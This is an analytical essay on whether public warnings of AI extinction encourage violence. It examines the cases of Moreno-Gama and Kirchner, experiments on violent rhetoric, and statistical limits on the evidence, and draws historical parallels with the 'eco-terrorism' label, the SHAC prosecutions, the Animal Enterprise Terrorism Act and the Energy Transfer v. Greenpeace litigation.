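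## Whether warnings of catastrophe make violence more likely

An extinction warning can be lawful and still make violence more likely. Critics who think such warnings do lead to more violence rely mostly on the histories of two men, Daniel Moreno-Gama and Sam Kirchner.

### Moreno-Gama's path

Moreno-Gama's only known recorded interview is in The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). ChatGPT came out in his second year of high school, and he was delighted because it would make his homework easier. Then he looked into how it worked and found Eliezer Yudkowsky's videos. He told the host, Andy Mills, that he had hoped Yudkowsky was wrong but had never seen a proper rebuttal. He argued in YouTube comments and talked about AI so much at home that his mother suggested he join an organisation. He joined PauseAI's server in 2024.

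He posted 34 messages there over about two years, fewer than two a month. His username came from the Butlerian Jihad, a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and a moderator told him that calls for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder. He also joined Stop AI's forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Goldman reports that, according to Stop AI, someone answered with a firm yes and he never posted there again.

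In late January he sounded fairly moderate. He called himself an "AI safetyist" who was fine with chatbots and opposed only general intelligence. He wanted laws to limit the size of data centres, and thought governments could regulate AI as they had other technologies. He said his message about "Luigi-ing" chief executives was a provocation that nobody should take literally. He thought killing Altman was "not practical" because the companies had unlimited resources.

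Between January and March, the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman published six long essays on Substack. In "A Eulogy for Man" he praised the Martyr and the Warrior, the latter being willing to kill and die for his ideas. He asked readers to follow their spirit and hoped to meet them again "in a different life". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that his tone hardened over time and that he called the development of AI "a race to the grave".

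In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Villalobos (2026) quotes a document that police found on the defendant in April. The defendant wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill", he "must lead by example". The document also contained a letter telling Altman that, if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

In January, Moreno-Gama said he objected to killing Altman because one attacker could achieve very little. A list of names and addresses, with an appeal to others to join in, looks like an answer to that objection. If so, his hope that others would copy him may have changed more than his belief in extinction, which he had held for well over a year. He could have got that hope from watching people excuse Luigi Mangione.

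That reading is based on a few short texts, and illness could also explain the change. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and is now receiving treatment, ABC7 San Francisco reports. Mills, who is not a clinician, thought he seemed "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old" in January. Both accounts could be true, since his parents said he had become ill recently.

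### Kirchner's path

Kirchner both heard and issued extinction warnings. He was 27 in November 2025, had a background in mechanical and electrical engineering, and had worked as a food delivery driver. After moving from Seattle to San Francisco, he lived in a homeless shelter for four months. Friends said he often talked about AI killing his sister. According to Weiss-Blatt in Techdirt, he told a podcast in 2024 that a criminal record did not matter if everyone was going to be dead soon.

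Kirchner's break with Stop AI began at a planning meeting on 16 November 2025, when he quarrelled with other members about the wording of messages for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, elected leader a few weeks earlier, wanted a more hopeful message than the gloomy one Kirchner favoured. That evening, Hall says, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. Kirchner apologised the next day, but also said the movement was going too slowly and he did not think nonviolence was working. Stop AI expelled him and told the police it was worried about what he might do.

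On 21 November he missed a court hearing over an earlier protest at OpenAI's doors. Members went to his flat and found it unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop still inside. They warned the police again and alerted the AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told staff to remove their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with the company's logo.

Accounts of what he had threatened differ. Callers told police that he had talked of going to OpenAI's offices to "murder people", and Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run* reported an alleged threat to shoot employees. Stop AI said publicly that it knew of no specific threat. He was still missing when Goldman wrote about him in April 2026.

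If Hall's account is right, Kirchner lost patience with peaceful methods because he thought time was short, as critics of extinction warnings would predict. But he broke with colleagues who were trying to make their message less frightening. His fear may have produced both his alarming language and his anger, rather than the language producing the anger. His friends thought he was struggling under the strain of his beliefs, and a person under that strain might lash out at whoever is nearest, as he allegedly did.

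### What the two histories cannot show

Critics cite these two men because of what they allegedly did. Longview's reporters interviewed Moreno-Gama before the attack, but they had noticed him because he was posting about violence, so even then he was not a typical listener. Anyone who looks for the causes of an attack on an AI company will probably find that the attacker had read something alarming about AI, because people rarely attack a company they have no complaint about. To learn whether the warnings made a difference, a researcher would also need to study people who watched the same videos and joined the same forums but hurt nobody, and ask what set the attackers apart. The difference might be illness, poverty, isolation or a fascination with Mangione, and the warnings might have mattered only in combination with one of these.

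The histories also cannot show what either man would have done if he had never heard of AI risk. Moreno-Gama might have found another cause, or kept arguing in comment sections without harming anyone.

Still, the histories show that a person can go from sincerely believing warnings of extinction to violence, or close to it, even when the groups he joins forbid violence. They give little idea how often this happens.

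### Experiments on violent language

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence because the researcher randomly assigns what each participant hears. Nathan Kalmoe, a political scientist, ran the best-known experiments on violent political language before the 2010 US midterm elections and published them in 2014 as *Fueling the Fire*. Two used nationally representative samples, and the third used a local sample. Each participant saw one of two versions of the same political advertisement, one with mild violent metaphors, such as a candidate's promise to "fight" for voters, and the other with neutral words. Kalmoe then measured support for violence against political authorities, for example by asking whether a few well-aimed bullets could fix some of the problems people have with government.

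Kalmoe wrote that violent metaphors in a political advertisement "multiply" support for violence among people with high trait aggression, a lasting tendency to become angry and hostile, and especially among young adults with that trait. This fits the worry that ordinary political language can affect a volatile minority even when most listeners ignore it. But he measured survey answers given right after people saw an advertisement. The effect may fade within hours, and most people who agree with a violent statement never hurt anyone.

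An extinction warning can avoid violent metaphor. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" predicts deaths without describing a fight or naming an enemy. Stop AI's phrase about OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone" is closer to what Kalmoe tested, and arguably stronger, because the group meant it literally. His results therefore give more support to Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to stop calling people murderers than to Shoshana Weissmann's demand that the warnings stop altogether. Kalmoe did not test literal predictions of death, which a critic could argue are more upsetting than a metaphor about fighting for jobs.

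In a 2006 study, Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues asked some Iranian students questions about their own deaths and others questions about a different unpleasant subject. The students then judged a fellow student who supported martyrdom attacks on the United States and one who opposed them. Those reminded of death preferred the supporter, while the others preferred the opponent. An extinction warning also reminds people that they will die, so it might make some of them more sympathetic to violence on behalf of their own side.

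There are good reasons for caution about this, too. Many Labs 4 repeated an early experiment from the same field in about 20 laboratories and did not find that thinking about death made people defend their own culture more strongly. In addition, the Iranian students already lived in a society where some people honoured martyrdom attacks. An American who hears a forecast about AI has no comparable tradition, though online admiration for Mangione could provide a small one.

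Survey questions about violence can also mislead. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that typical surveys put American support for partisan violence at about 18.5 per cent, but this fell to about 2.9 per cent when they asked clearer questions and accounted for inattentive respondents. Careless answers also greatly exaggerated the link between support for violence and people's other traits. Random assignment protects Kalmoe's comparison from much of this problem, but an ordinary poll on violence over AI would lack that protection. If such a poll found that one in six people would excuse an attack on an AI executive, that result could come largely from people clicking at random.

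Polls about AI ask about worry more often than about support for violence. A Stanford report found that 64 per cent of Americans were nervous about AI products and services in 2025, against 52 per cent of people across the countries surveyed, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nervousness is a poor measure of support for violence, because using it that way would class more than half of the adults surveyed as potential attackers.

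### Earlier violence against technology

People attacked scientists and engineers long before extinction warnings about AI became common. Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs because he believed industrial technology was destroying human freedom. In 2011 a Mexican group injured two professors at a technical university with a parcel bomb, as part of a campaign against nanotechnology. The next year Italian anarchists shot the chief executive of a nuclear engineering company in the leg.

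Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, traces this tradition of anti-tech extremism in his book *Stop the Machines*. He covers insurrectionary anarchists, who want to bring down the state and capitalism by direct attack; eco-extremists, who regard civilisation as the enemy of nature; and ecofascists, who combine environmentalism with racism. These movements disagree about a great deal, but they all treat technology as a single system that they must destroy. PauseAI, by contrast, wants to stop one kind of AI until developers can make it safe, and Moreno-Gama did not object to chatbots.

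Lubrano told Goldman that people too easily confuse violent enemies of technology with groups that campaign for regulation or a pause. He thinks AI now brings together many fears about technology, because armies use it in war, employers use it to monitor workers and governments use it to watch demonstrators. He also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the fact that campaign groups exist. He says the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints, and that ignoring similar complaints now could feed resentment.

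The older attacks show that violence against technologists can occur without extinction warnings, but warnings could add to it by giving a new group of people a reason to attack. The Luddite comparison is also inexact, because Luddites were defending their livelihoods alongside their neighbours, whereas Moreno-Gama acted alone, as far as anyone knows, over a danger that had not yet harmed him.

Combs reported that some experts also blame the AI industry's forecasts for making people desperate. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attacks reminded him of the late 19th century, when rapid industrial change contributed to both anarchism and the early labour movement. He thought the attacker was most likely a disturbed individual, but also that institutions were lagging behind the technology and many people were anxious. According to the Stanford report,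 nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and company leaders have encouraged that expectation. Three days after the firebomb, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that AI would change the economy substantially.

Like the case against extinction warnings, this argument is weak because it relies on historical comparison, expert opinion and a few incidents. Anyone who thinks one quotation from Moreno-Gama proves the guilt of "doomers" has to accept that another might prove the industry's. In "A Eulogy for Man" he asked whether people should "just lay back" now that the men at the top had made the choice for them. He also complained to Mills that AI's enthusiasts talk about improving people's lives but never ask for their consent. He heard in Yudkowsky's videos how bad the outcome would be, but the companies' confidence may have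 helped persuade him that ordinary people had no say in it.

### Millions of listeners and a handful of attackers

Nobody knows how many people have heard an extinction warning, but the number is certainly in the millions. Newspapers around the world reported the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, and one documentary about Stop AI drew 60,000 views. If 20 million Americans have heard a warning and taken it seriously, and Moreno-Gama and Kirchner are the only two who turned to violence or threatened it, the rate is one in 10 million. The police can therefore infer almost nothing about whether someone is dangerous from his belief in the warnings.

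A low rate of violence among people who hear the warnings does not prove that the warnings are harmless. Most smokers never get lung cancer, yet smoking causes most cases of it. To measure the effect of the warnings, researchers would have to compare the rate among listeners with the rate among similar people who never heard a warning. The comparison has to include violence of every kind. Fewer people would attack AI companies to prevent extinction without the warnings, but if the same people would have attacked politicians or insurance executives instead, the warnings changed the targets and not the amount of violence.

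We can learn little from the present cases about whether warnings make violence more likely. Suppose that over some period these 20 million people would commit one serious attack on average without the warnings, and that the warnings either have no effect or double the number to two. The probabilities below assume that attacks happen independently.

| Attacks observed | Chance if warnings have no effect | Chance if warnings double the rate |
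|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |

If only the attack on Altman's home is counted, the evidence slightly favours no effect. Adding Kirchner makes it slightly favour a doubling, although his only alleged violence was against a colleague. Neither result should change anyone's mind much. Both also rest on a guess that the normal rate is one attack a year, and a different guess would change them. Even if researchers knew that rate was exactly right, they would need about ten years of records to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

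Both sides can feel confident given the same numbers. A safety advocate can correctly say that 19,999,998 of the 20 million listeners did nothing violent, and her critic can correctly reply that doubling the rate of attacks would be a serious harm. In this example, silencing every warning would prevent one attack but keep 20 million people from hearing about a danger they might want their government to deal with.

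### How researchers could test stochastic terrorism

The stochastic terrorism hypothesis predicts that attacks on a target will be more common where more people hear hostile speech about it. Researchers have tested similar predictions for other kinds of speech.

David Yanagizawa-Drott studied a radio station that urged Hutu listeners to kill Tutsi during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so he could compare places that differed mainly in whether people could hear it. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10 per cent of the violence. In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when online hostility to refugees was high, attacks on refugees rose more in places where people used Facebook heavily. The difference shrank when the internet or Facebook went down, which suggests that the posts contributed to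 the attacks.

These studies are strong evidence that words can cause violence. But the Rwandan station was calling for murder during a genocide, and the German posts expressed hostility to an identifiable group who lived nearby. A forecast about AI doesn't closely resemble either. Accusing named executives of murder is more similar, so if the hypothesis is right, such accusations should be more dangerous than forecasts that blame nobody.

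An experiment could test part of that prediction. Researchers could assign people to read a neutral article about AI, an extinction warning, the same warning with an accusation against a particular executive, or the warning with a lawful way to act on it, such as a bill to support. They would then ask carefully worded questions about violence, check that participants were paying attention and, as Kalmoe did, measure trait aggression. If only the accusation raised support for violence, advocates would have good reason to drop accusations and keep their forecasts. If the plain warning raised it just as much, careful wording would not solve the problem. If no version made a difference, the critics' case would be weaker, though an experiment with a few thousand people could still miss an effect on one person in a million.

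To study conduct as well as opinions, researchers could count violent threats, which are much more common than attacks. They could check whether threats rise after a widely read warning, and whether they rise most where the most people saw it. Timing alone would not show that the warning caused the rise, because a powerful new model can set off extinction warnings, fears about jobs and angry news coverage in the same week. Researchers would need something that, like the Rwandan hills, varied people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a podcast that a platform happened to recommend to only some users. They would also need the threat records, which the police and the AI companies mostly hold.

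## How environmental and animal rights campaigners were tied to violence

For more than 40 years, opponents of environmental and animal rights campaigners in the United States have accused peaceful groups of encouraging violence. People in both movements did commit crimes, far more than anyone has committed to stop AI. The two movements are still a useful comparison, but campaigners who went quiet might have feared either the accusation or being caught for crimes they had committed.

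### Where "eco-terrorism" came from

Most accounts credit Ron Arnold with coining the term "eco-terrorism". Arnold spent years in the environmental movement, then turned against it and became executive vice president of the Center for the Defense of Free Enterprise, which has ties to the mining and timber industries. According to POV's *If a Tree Falls* (2011), he defined eco-terrorism as a "crime committed to save nature". That definition would cover a protester who sits in a tree on a logging company's land.

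Arnold introduced the term in *Eco-Terrorism* (1983), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, where he described serious sabotage. In May 1982 somebody blew up four transformers at an electricity substation in British Columbia, causing $6 million of damage. A year earlier, somebody had firebombed a helicopter a timber company was leasing to spray herbicide, and two masked women told reporters that their group had done it in self-defence.

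Arnold accused respectable environmental groups of promoting sabotage "indirectly" by publishing radicals' articles, taking their advertisements and refusing to disown them. This was harder to disprove than the conspiracy many victims suspected, perhaps with Moscow behind it, which Arnold did not believe in. He drew on the anthropologist Luther Gerlach's finding that moderate groups benefit from radicals because radicals make the moderates' demands look reasonable.

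Arnold had told Michael McCloskey, the Sierra Club's executive director, that the club should publicly disavow people who wanted to destroy industrial civilisation. McCloskey answered that the club had no more duty to go around denouncing extremists than Republicans and Democrats had to condemn the far right and far left. Arnold took this refusal as support for his theory. In April 2026, by contrast, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the firebombing at once, yet Garry Tan still called it the predictable endpoint of their ideology. McCloskey might have gained little by agreeing to Arnold's request.

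Some scholars thought that apocalyptic beliefs made environmentalists dangerous. *Religion violence and radical environmentalism* (Taylor, 1998) recounts that Martha Lee, who studied the radical group Earth First!, expected the greatest threat to come from "millenarian" factions, which believed a catastrophe would sweep away the existing order. Arnold used her work to argue that eco-terrorism was already widespread. Lee's forecast, which is close to what Jordyn Abrams now argues about extinction warnings, was partly right, as arson by radical environmentalists increased in the late 1990s. But the arsonists had killed nobody by 2005, and the increase alone does not show that belief in a coming collapse distinguished them from radicals who did not commit arson.

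Arnold's term reached Congress within five years. In *Ecoterrorism*, the sociologist David Pellow argues that conservative media and politicians then brought it into national debate, and that hearings and laws against eco-terrorism in most states followed. Pellow has sat on Greenpeace USA's board, so he is not a neutral observer, but officials did adopt the word. John Lewis, a senior FBI counterterrorism official, warned the Senate Judiciary Committee about "eco-terrorists" in *Testimony of John E. Lewis* (2004).

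### The Senate hearing of 2005

Lewis went further on 18 May 2005, when the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works held a hearing on the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF). Small groups of people committed arson, vandalism or theft and then claimed the crime under one of these names, but neither was an organisation in the usual sense.

Lewis told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the "No. 1 domestic terrorism threat" was "the eco-terrorism animal rights movement, if you will" (*Eco-Terrorism Specifically Examining the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front*, 2007). He based the ranking on how often the extremists struck and how much damage they did. They had claimed more than 1,200 crimes between January 1990 and June 2004. One fire in San Diego in 2003 destroyed a half-built apartment block and cost the developer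 about $22 million. By one senator's account, the arsonists left a banner reading "If you build it, we will burn it". The banner is worded like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but the people who wrote it were threatening to do the harm themselves.

Ranking the threats by deaths would have put environmental extremists lower. Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that the Oklahoma City bomber had killed 168 people and that environmental extremists had killed no one. Lewis thought this was luck, and his ranking was defensible, since an arsonist cannot control a fire. Barack Obama, then a senator, noted in a written statement that the FBI had counted about 60 of these crimes in 2004, against more than 7,400 hate crimes in 2003.

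The committee's chairman, James Inhofe of Oklahoma, also wanted to examine the people around the arsonists. He said "mainstream activists" had given ALF and ELF money, members and publicity. Steven Best, a professor at the University of Texas at El Paso, had spoken publicly in support of attacks on laboratories, and Inhofe accused him of crossing the line into criminal incitement. Best's speeches were almost certainly lawful under the Brandenburg test. Inhofe used the word "incite" as loosely as Sriram Krishnan did in 2026, but his committee could issue subpoenas. He said it might subpoena Best and Ingrid Newkirk, the president of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), who had both declined his invitation to testify.

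Most of the evidence against mainstream groups came from David Martosko of the Center for Consumer Freedom, which restaurant and food companies help fund. Some of it was substantial, such as his testimony that PETA had paid more than $70,000 towards the legal defence of Rodney Coronado, who burned a laboratory at Michigan State University. Paying a defendant's lawyers is lawful, but it is a closer connection than sharing his opinions. Martosko also cited a prosecutor's claim that Newkirk had known about the arson beforehand. Under questioning from Lautenberg, he conceded that he was only repeating the prosecutor, who had never charged her.

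When Inhofe asked for other examples, Martosko named the Sierra Club. One of its board members, Paul Watson, had reportedly told a conference that there was nothing wrong with being a terrorist "as long as you win". Martosko also urged the senators to have colleagues re-examine the tax exemptions of groups that had helped fund the extremists, even indirectly.

Senator James Jeffords had rejected guilt by association in his opening statement, saying that the Oklahoma City bomber's membership of the National Rifle Association did not make the association responsible for the bombing. Lautenberg asked Lewis whether Al Qaeda, Hamas and Hezbollah were terrorist organisations, and Lewis said yes each time. When Lautenberg asked about "Right to Life", Lewis said that would need a longer explanation, because some such groups contained both law-abiding members and radicals. Lautenberg wanted him to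 draw the same distinction for environmentalists.

Lautenberg later asked in writing whether the crimes should tarnish legitimate organisations. Lewis answered that they should not, as long as the organisations gave the criminals no support, "either tangible or intangible". Tangible support might be cash or a van, but Lewis didn't explain what intangible support meant. It could be a message of encouragement, a sympathetic article about an arsonist's motives, or perhaps the silence that Arnold had complained about. Activists could not tell from this answer what they could write without attracting the FBI's attention.

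The FBI publicised the testimony in *When Talk Turns to Terror* (2005). The text, but not the headline, distinguished extremists from activists who work "to change policies peacefully".

Inhofe said that because of his committee's investigation, ALF and ELF no longer received donations through the internet. He also said that Amazon had removed its advertisement from ELF's website. The advertisement had earned ELF commissions on books, some of which were presumably lawful to sell. But ALF's site carried instructions for making firebombs, so few people would call this a loss of lawful advocacy.

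Mainstream groups that fell silent are harder to find. Nine of them, including Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, sent the committee a letter condemning violence and went on campaigning. In November 2004 ALF raided laboratories at the University of Iowa. The university's president, David Skorton, refused a request to stop Best from speaking there two months later, although he publicly rejected much of what Best said.

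The chilling effect Skorton described was on scientists. ALF had sent the media the names, home addresses and telephone numbers of Iowa researchers, along with their partners' names. He told the senators that those researchers now lived with "fear and anger", and he worried about the discoveries that researchers in "a chilled environment" would never make. Anyone weighing the harm of the incitement accusation also has to weigh the harm of intimidating researchers. OpenAI's staff, for example, were hiding their badges after Kirchner's reported threats.

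### The FBI's investigations of Greenpeace and PETA

When Lewis testified, the FBI was already investigating some of the groups the senators argued about. Members of Congress later asked whether the bureau had picked them for their opinions. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, an internal watchdog, examined the FBI's work from 2001 to 2006 on PETA, Greenpeace USA, a peace centre in Pittsburgh, the pacifist Catholic Worker movement and a Quaker activist in Washington state, and published its report in September 2010.

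The Inspector General found no case in which agents had chosen a target because of its speech. But he found that they had opened some investigations on weak facts, sometimes with little sign of a federal crime, and had kept some open too long. Agents had also filed some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience under "Acts of Terrorism", which put the people under investigation on a watch list. FBI Director Robert Mueller had given Congress a false explanation for the surveillance of an antiwar event because his staff had misinformed him.

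The groups' cases differed a good deal:

- **PETA.** Agents wanted to know whether PETA's leaders were funding or directing ALF's crimes. The Inspector General accepted the reasons for most of these investigations. But he thought agents had no grounds at all for investigating one person, and they kept one case open for six years.
- **Greenpeace in Alaska.** Agents had evidence that protesters might break a federal law on damaging energy facilities, and the Inspector General thought the investigation justified.
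- **Greenpeace in Texas.** Agents feared trouble at ExxonMobil's shareholder meeting in May 2004. According to NBC DFW, nobody disrupted the meeting, but agents put four activists on a terrorist watch list and secretly installed at least two cameras. They kept the case open for three years with little or no reason to suspect a federal crime.

The Texas investigation also covered protests against Kimberly-Clark, the maker of Kleenex, over the forests its wood came from. MuckRock's *FBI files on Greenpeace paint activism as a crime* describes a terrorism task force report on those protests under the heading "Animal Rights/Environmental Extremists Matters", a label earlier used for people who burned buildings.

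The FBI stressed that the Inspector General had found no instance of targeting over free speech. It also said that nobody had told it to reform its procedures, according to Deutsche Welle's *Secret surveillance*. That is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's six recommendations, all of which the FBI had agreed to. One was that agents record the specific federal crime they suspected before they investigated an advocacy group.

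In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI improperly investigated activists, Justice Department review finds* (2010), Greenpeace and PETA both responded to the findings, and neither said the investigations had silenced it. Greenpeace kept up its campaign against Kimberly-Clark until 2009, when the company agreed to change where it bought its wood. Activists cannot be frightened by an investigation they don't know about, so any chilling effect would have come from suspicion beforehand or from the news in 2010. The Inspector General was deciding whether agents had broken their own rules, so he had no reason to measure whether people had stopped going to meetings.

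Crime complicates the Texas case less than cases elsewhere. The FBI had some reason to investigate PETA, which had paid an arsonist's legal bills, but nobody has suggested that the four Dallas activists burned anything. If one of them had given up campaigning after learning about the cameras, the label would be a good explanation. As far as press reports show, none of them has come forward to say so.

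### The SHAC convictions

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) formed in Britain in 1999 after a television programme showed staff abusing animals at Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tests drugs and chemicals on animals. SHAC wanted to close the company. It published the home addresses of Huntingdon's directors, and activists vandalised their houses and cars. In 2001 three masked people beat the managing director outside his home. When Huntingdon moved its financial base to the United States, SHAC opened a branch there.

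SHAC's American branch targeted anyone who did business with Huntingdon, including its bank and its insurance broker. One executive at the broker, Sally Dillenback, found her home address on SHAC's website, along with her children's names, their school, the family's church and the number plate of their car. On the site, SHAC reported vandalism at other people's homes, congratulated the unnamed vandals and said it had nothing to do with them. It also reprinted a list of "Top 20 Terror Tactics", which included firebombing cars, followed by the words "Now don't go getting any funny ideas!" SHAC also organised mass online attacks that helped crash Huntingdon's computers, at a cost of more than $400,000.

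In 2006 a federal jury in New Jersey convicted SHAC's American branch and six campaigners under a 1992 law, the Animal Enterprise Protection Act, and laws against stalking and telephone harassment. The judge sentenced the campaigners to between one and six years in prison. The defendants argued that they had mostly just run a website, and that the 1992 law was so unclear that protesters would hold back lawful speech to be safe. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected both arguments in *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009) and upheld every conviction.

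The court did not treat all the campaigners' speech alike:

| What the campaigners said or published | The court's view |
|---|---|
| General praise for break-ins and vandalism that had already happened | Protected |
| Joshua Harper's speeches in favour of illegal tactics | Protected, but usable as evidence that he had joined a conspiracy |
| Posts that gave the time and the tools for an online attack | Incitement |
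| Posts and protests that used past attacks to frighten the next target | True threats |

The posts about online attacks were not protected under the Brandenburg test because they gave supporters a date and a link, and supporters then took part. The reasoning on threats was similar to the Ninth Circuit's in the "wanted" posters case. SHAC's targets had seen what happened to other people on the list, so they did not need an explicit threat to be afraid.

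Two parts of the ruling should worry cautious campaigners. Harper's speeches were lawful, but they helped to convict him because a jury could infer from them that he had agreed to the illegal campaign. Judge Julio Fuentes also treated the defendants' heavy use of encryption as a sign that they knew they risked prosecution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. appeals court upholds convictions of animal-rights activists charged under terrorism statute* (2009). Many people with nothing to hide now encrypt their messages by default.

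One of the three judges, Michael Fisher, would have overturned the convictions under the 1992 law protecting animal enterprises because he saw no evidence of an agreement to disrupt Huntingdon itself, as opposed to its bank and its broker. FindLaw's *A First Amendment Challenge to Animal Activists' Convictions* quotes him. Its writer, a lawyer, first thought that another defendant, Lauren Gazzola, had committed a crime by what she said at a protest, but changed her mind when she learned the context, which was that police had stood by unconcerned while some protesters laughed.

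SHAC's American branch stopped speaking because its leaders were in prison. Most of what it had published was home addresses and reports of attacks, which the court had good reason to see as threats, so its silence is not evidence that lawful speech was chilled. That evidence would have to come from animal rights activists who had threatened nobody.

### The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act and Blum v. Holder

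In November 2006, months after the SHAC trial, Congress replaced the 1992 law with the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, adding the word "terrorism" to the title. The Act covers businesses connected to an animal enterprise, which closed the gap that Fisher later pointed out. It also makes it a crime to put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury through a course of "threats, vandalism, harassment or intimidation" (quoted in JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses challenge to animal rights protest law*, 2013).

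Congress added that the Act does not forbid peaceful picketing or other speech protected by the First Amendment. But the Act punishes anyone who intentionally causes the "loss of any real or personal property", and the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group, argues in *Update on CCR's Animal Enterprise Terrorism Case* that this includes lost profits. If so, a successful boycott of a fur shop could be a crime. The New York City Bar Association argued in its *Amicus Brief* (2013) that the terrorism label alone was enough to discourage leafleting, protests and boycotts.

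Early prosecutions gave these critics some support. In 2009 federal prosecutors charged four activists in California, partly for chanting, chalking slogans and handing out fliers about animal researchers, some of it outside the researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the case the next year because prosecutors had not specified which acts were crimes.

Five activists sued in 2011 to have the Act struck down, with the Center for Constitutional Rights representing them. Each described something that the Act had stopped them or others from doing:

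- Sarahjane Blum wanted to film conditions at a foie gras farm in Minnesota and campaign against restaurants that served its products.
- Ryan Shapiro wanted to document conditions on farms. He still gave out leaflets and spoke in public, but thought this less effective.
- Lana Lehr, who ran a group that defends rabbits, wanted to hand out leaflets at restaurants that served rabbit, and to bring live rabbits with her.
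- Iver Robert Johnson said he could not campaign effectively because other activists were too frightened to join him.
- Lauren Gazzola, who had served a prison sentence in the SHAC case, no longer felt free to defend illegal protest in speeches, even in terms that fell short of incitement.

They lost without a ruling on whether the Act was constitutional. In *Blum v. Holder* (2014), Judge Sandra Lynch of the First Circuit held that they lacked standing because they had not shown the concrete injury a federal court requires before it will hear a case. Nobody had prosecuted them under the Act or threatened to. The government told the court that the Act did not cover what they planned to do and that it did not intend to prosecute them for it. Lynch concluded that their fear of prosecution was too speculative to count as an injury, and that they could not create an injury by choosing to keep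 quiet. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2014.

*Blum* is the best evidence in the history of the eco-terrorism label that activists gave up lawful speech, because both the activists and the speech are identified. Lynch did not find that they were exaggerating. A court that dismisses a case at this early stage assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so her ruling means only that an unreasonable fear is not enough to bring a case. Even if Blum misread the Act and had no good reason to shelve her film, the public did not get to see it.

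There is reason to be careful with the activists' accounts, though, because they wrote them for a lawsuit they could win only by showing that the Act had harmed them. Gazzola had spent years in prison for conduct that included stalking, which might make anybody speak more carefully, whatever Congress had called the law. Criminal conduct does less to explain the silence of Lehr, who wanted to stand outside a restaurant with a rabbit. The effect of the word "terrorism" also cannot be separated from the effect of the penalties in this case, because Congress introduced them together.

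The ruling is discouraging for safety advocates. Blum could point to a criminal statute, but an AI researcher who turns down a podcast because a White House adviser blamed "the doomers" for a firebombing has no statute to challenge. A court would probably find the researcher's fear even more speculative than Blum's.

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

Private companies can also tie campaigners to violence, and the penalties can be very large. In 2016 and 2017 thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to stop the Dakota Access Pipeline, which the tribe feared would pollute its water and damage sacred sites. Many protested peacefully, but others trespassed, fought with police and damaged equipment. The disorder was costly, and the federal government paid North Dakota $27.8 million to settle a claim that it had failed to control the protesters, according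 to Law360's *North Dakota, DOJ Settle DAPL Case For Verdict Amount*.

The pipeline's developer, Energy Transfer, sued Greenpeace and others in federal court in 2017 under a racketeering law, accusing them of inciting and funding terrorism. A judge dismissed the suit in 2019, reasoning that people do not form a criminal enterprise by donating to a cause they support. Energy Transfer then sued in a North Dakota court without the racketeering claim. It accused Greenpeace of training and equipping protesters who trespassed and damaged property, and of conspiring with them. It also accused Greenpeace of defamation, for saying among other things that the company had deliberately destroyed burial grounds, and of using such statements to turn the company's banks against it.

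Greenpeace replied that Indigenous people had led the protests and that it had played a small, nonviolent part. Its international organisation, based in the Netherlands, said it had only signed an open letter to the banks, along with hundreds of other groups.

The trial opened on 24 February 2025. On 19 March the jury found for Energy Transfer and awarded it about $667 million. Judge James Gion later cut this to about $345 million, partly because the jury had compensated the company twice for some losses. On 2 November 2026 he refused to order a new trial, and Bismarck Source's *Judge Refuses Second Trial in $345 Million Dakota Access Pipeline Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he rejected Greenpeace's argument about biased jurors. The same day Greenpeace (2026) announced that it would appeal to North Dakota's Supreme Court, and the $345 million judgment stands in the meantime.

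Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", which a company brings mainly to exhaust its critics. *Energy Transfer SLAPP case* (Smith, 2026) sets out Greenpeace's objections to the trial. Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands under European rules against such lawsuits, and *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported in June that the case was moving forward. The jury verdict makes the SLAPP label harder to defend, since a suit that wins at trial is not obviously baseless, though a higher court may still decide that this one should have failed.

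Greenpeace has not gone quiet. In *Energy Transfer's SLAPP*, on Greenpeace International's website, Bigda writes that the company's attempt at retaliation "has failed" and has strengthened resistance. Greenpeace has reasons to tell its supporters that it is undaunted and to tell judges that the suit endangers free speech, so neither statement is strong evidence. It has also not yet had to pay the judgment, which is far larger than its American organisations could afford. If the judgment survives the appeal, they could go bankrupt, which would silence them more thoroughly than any label.

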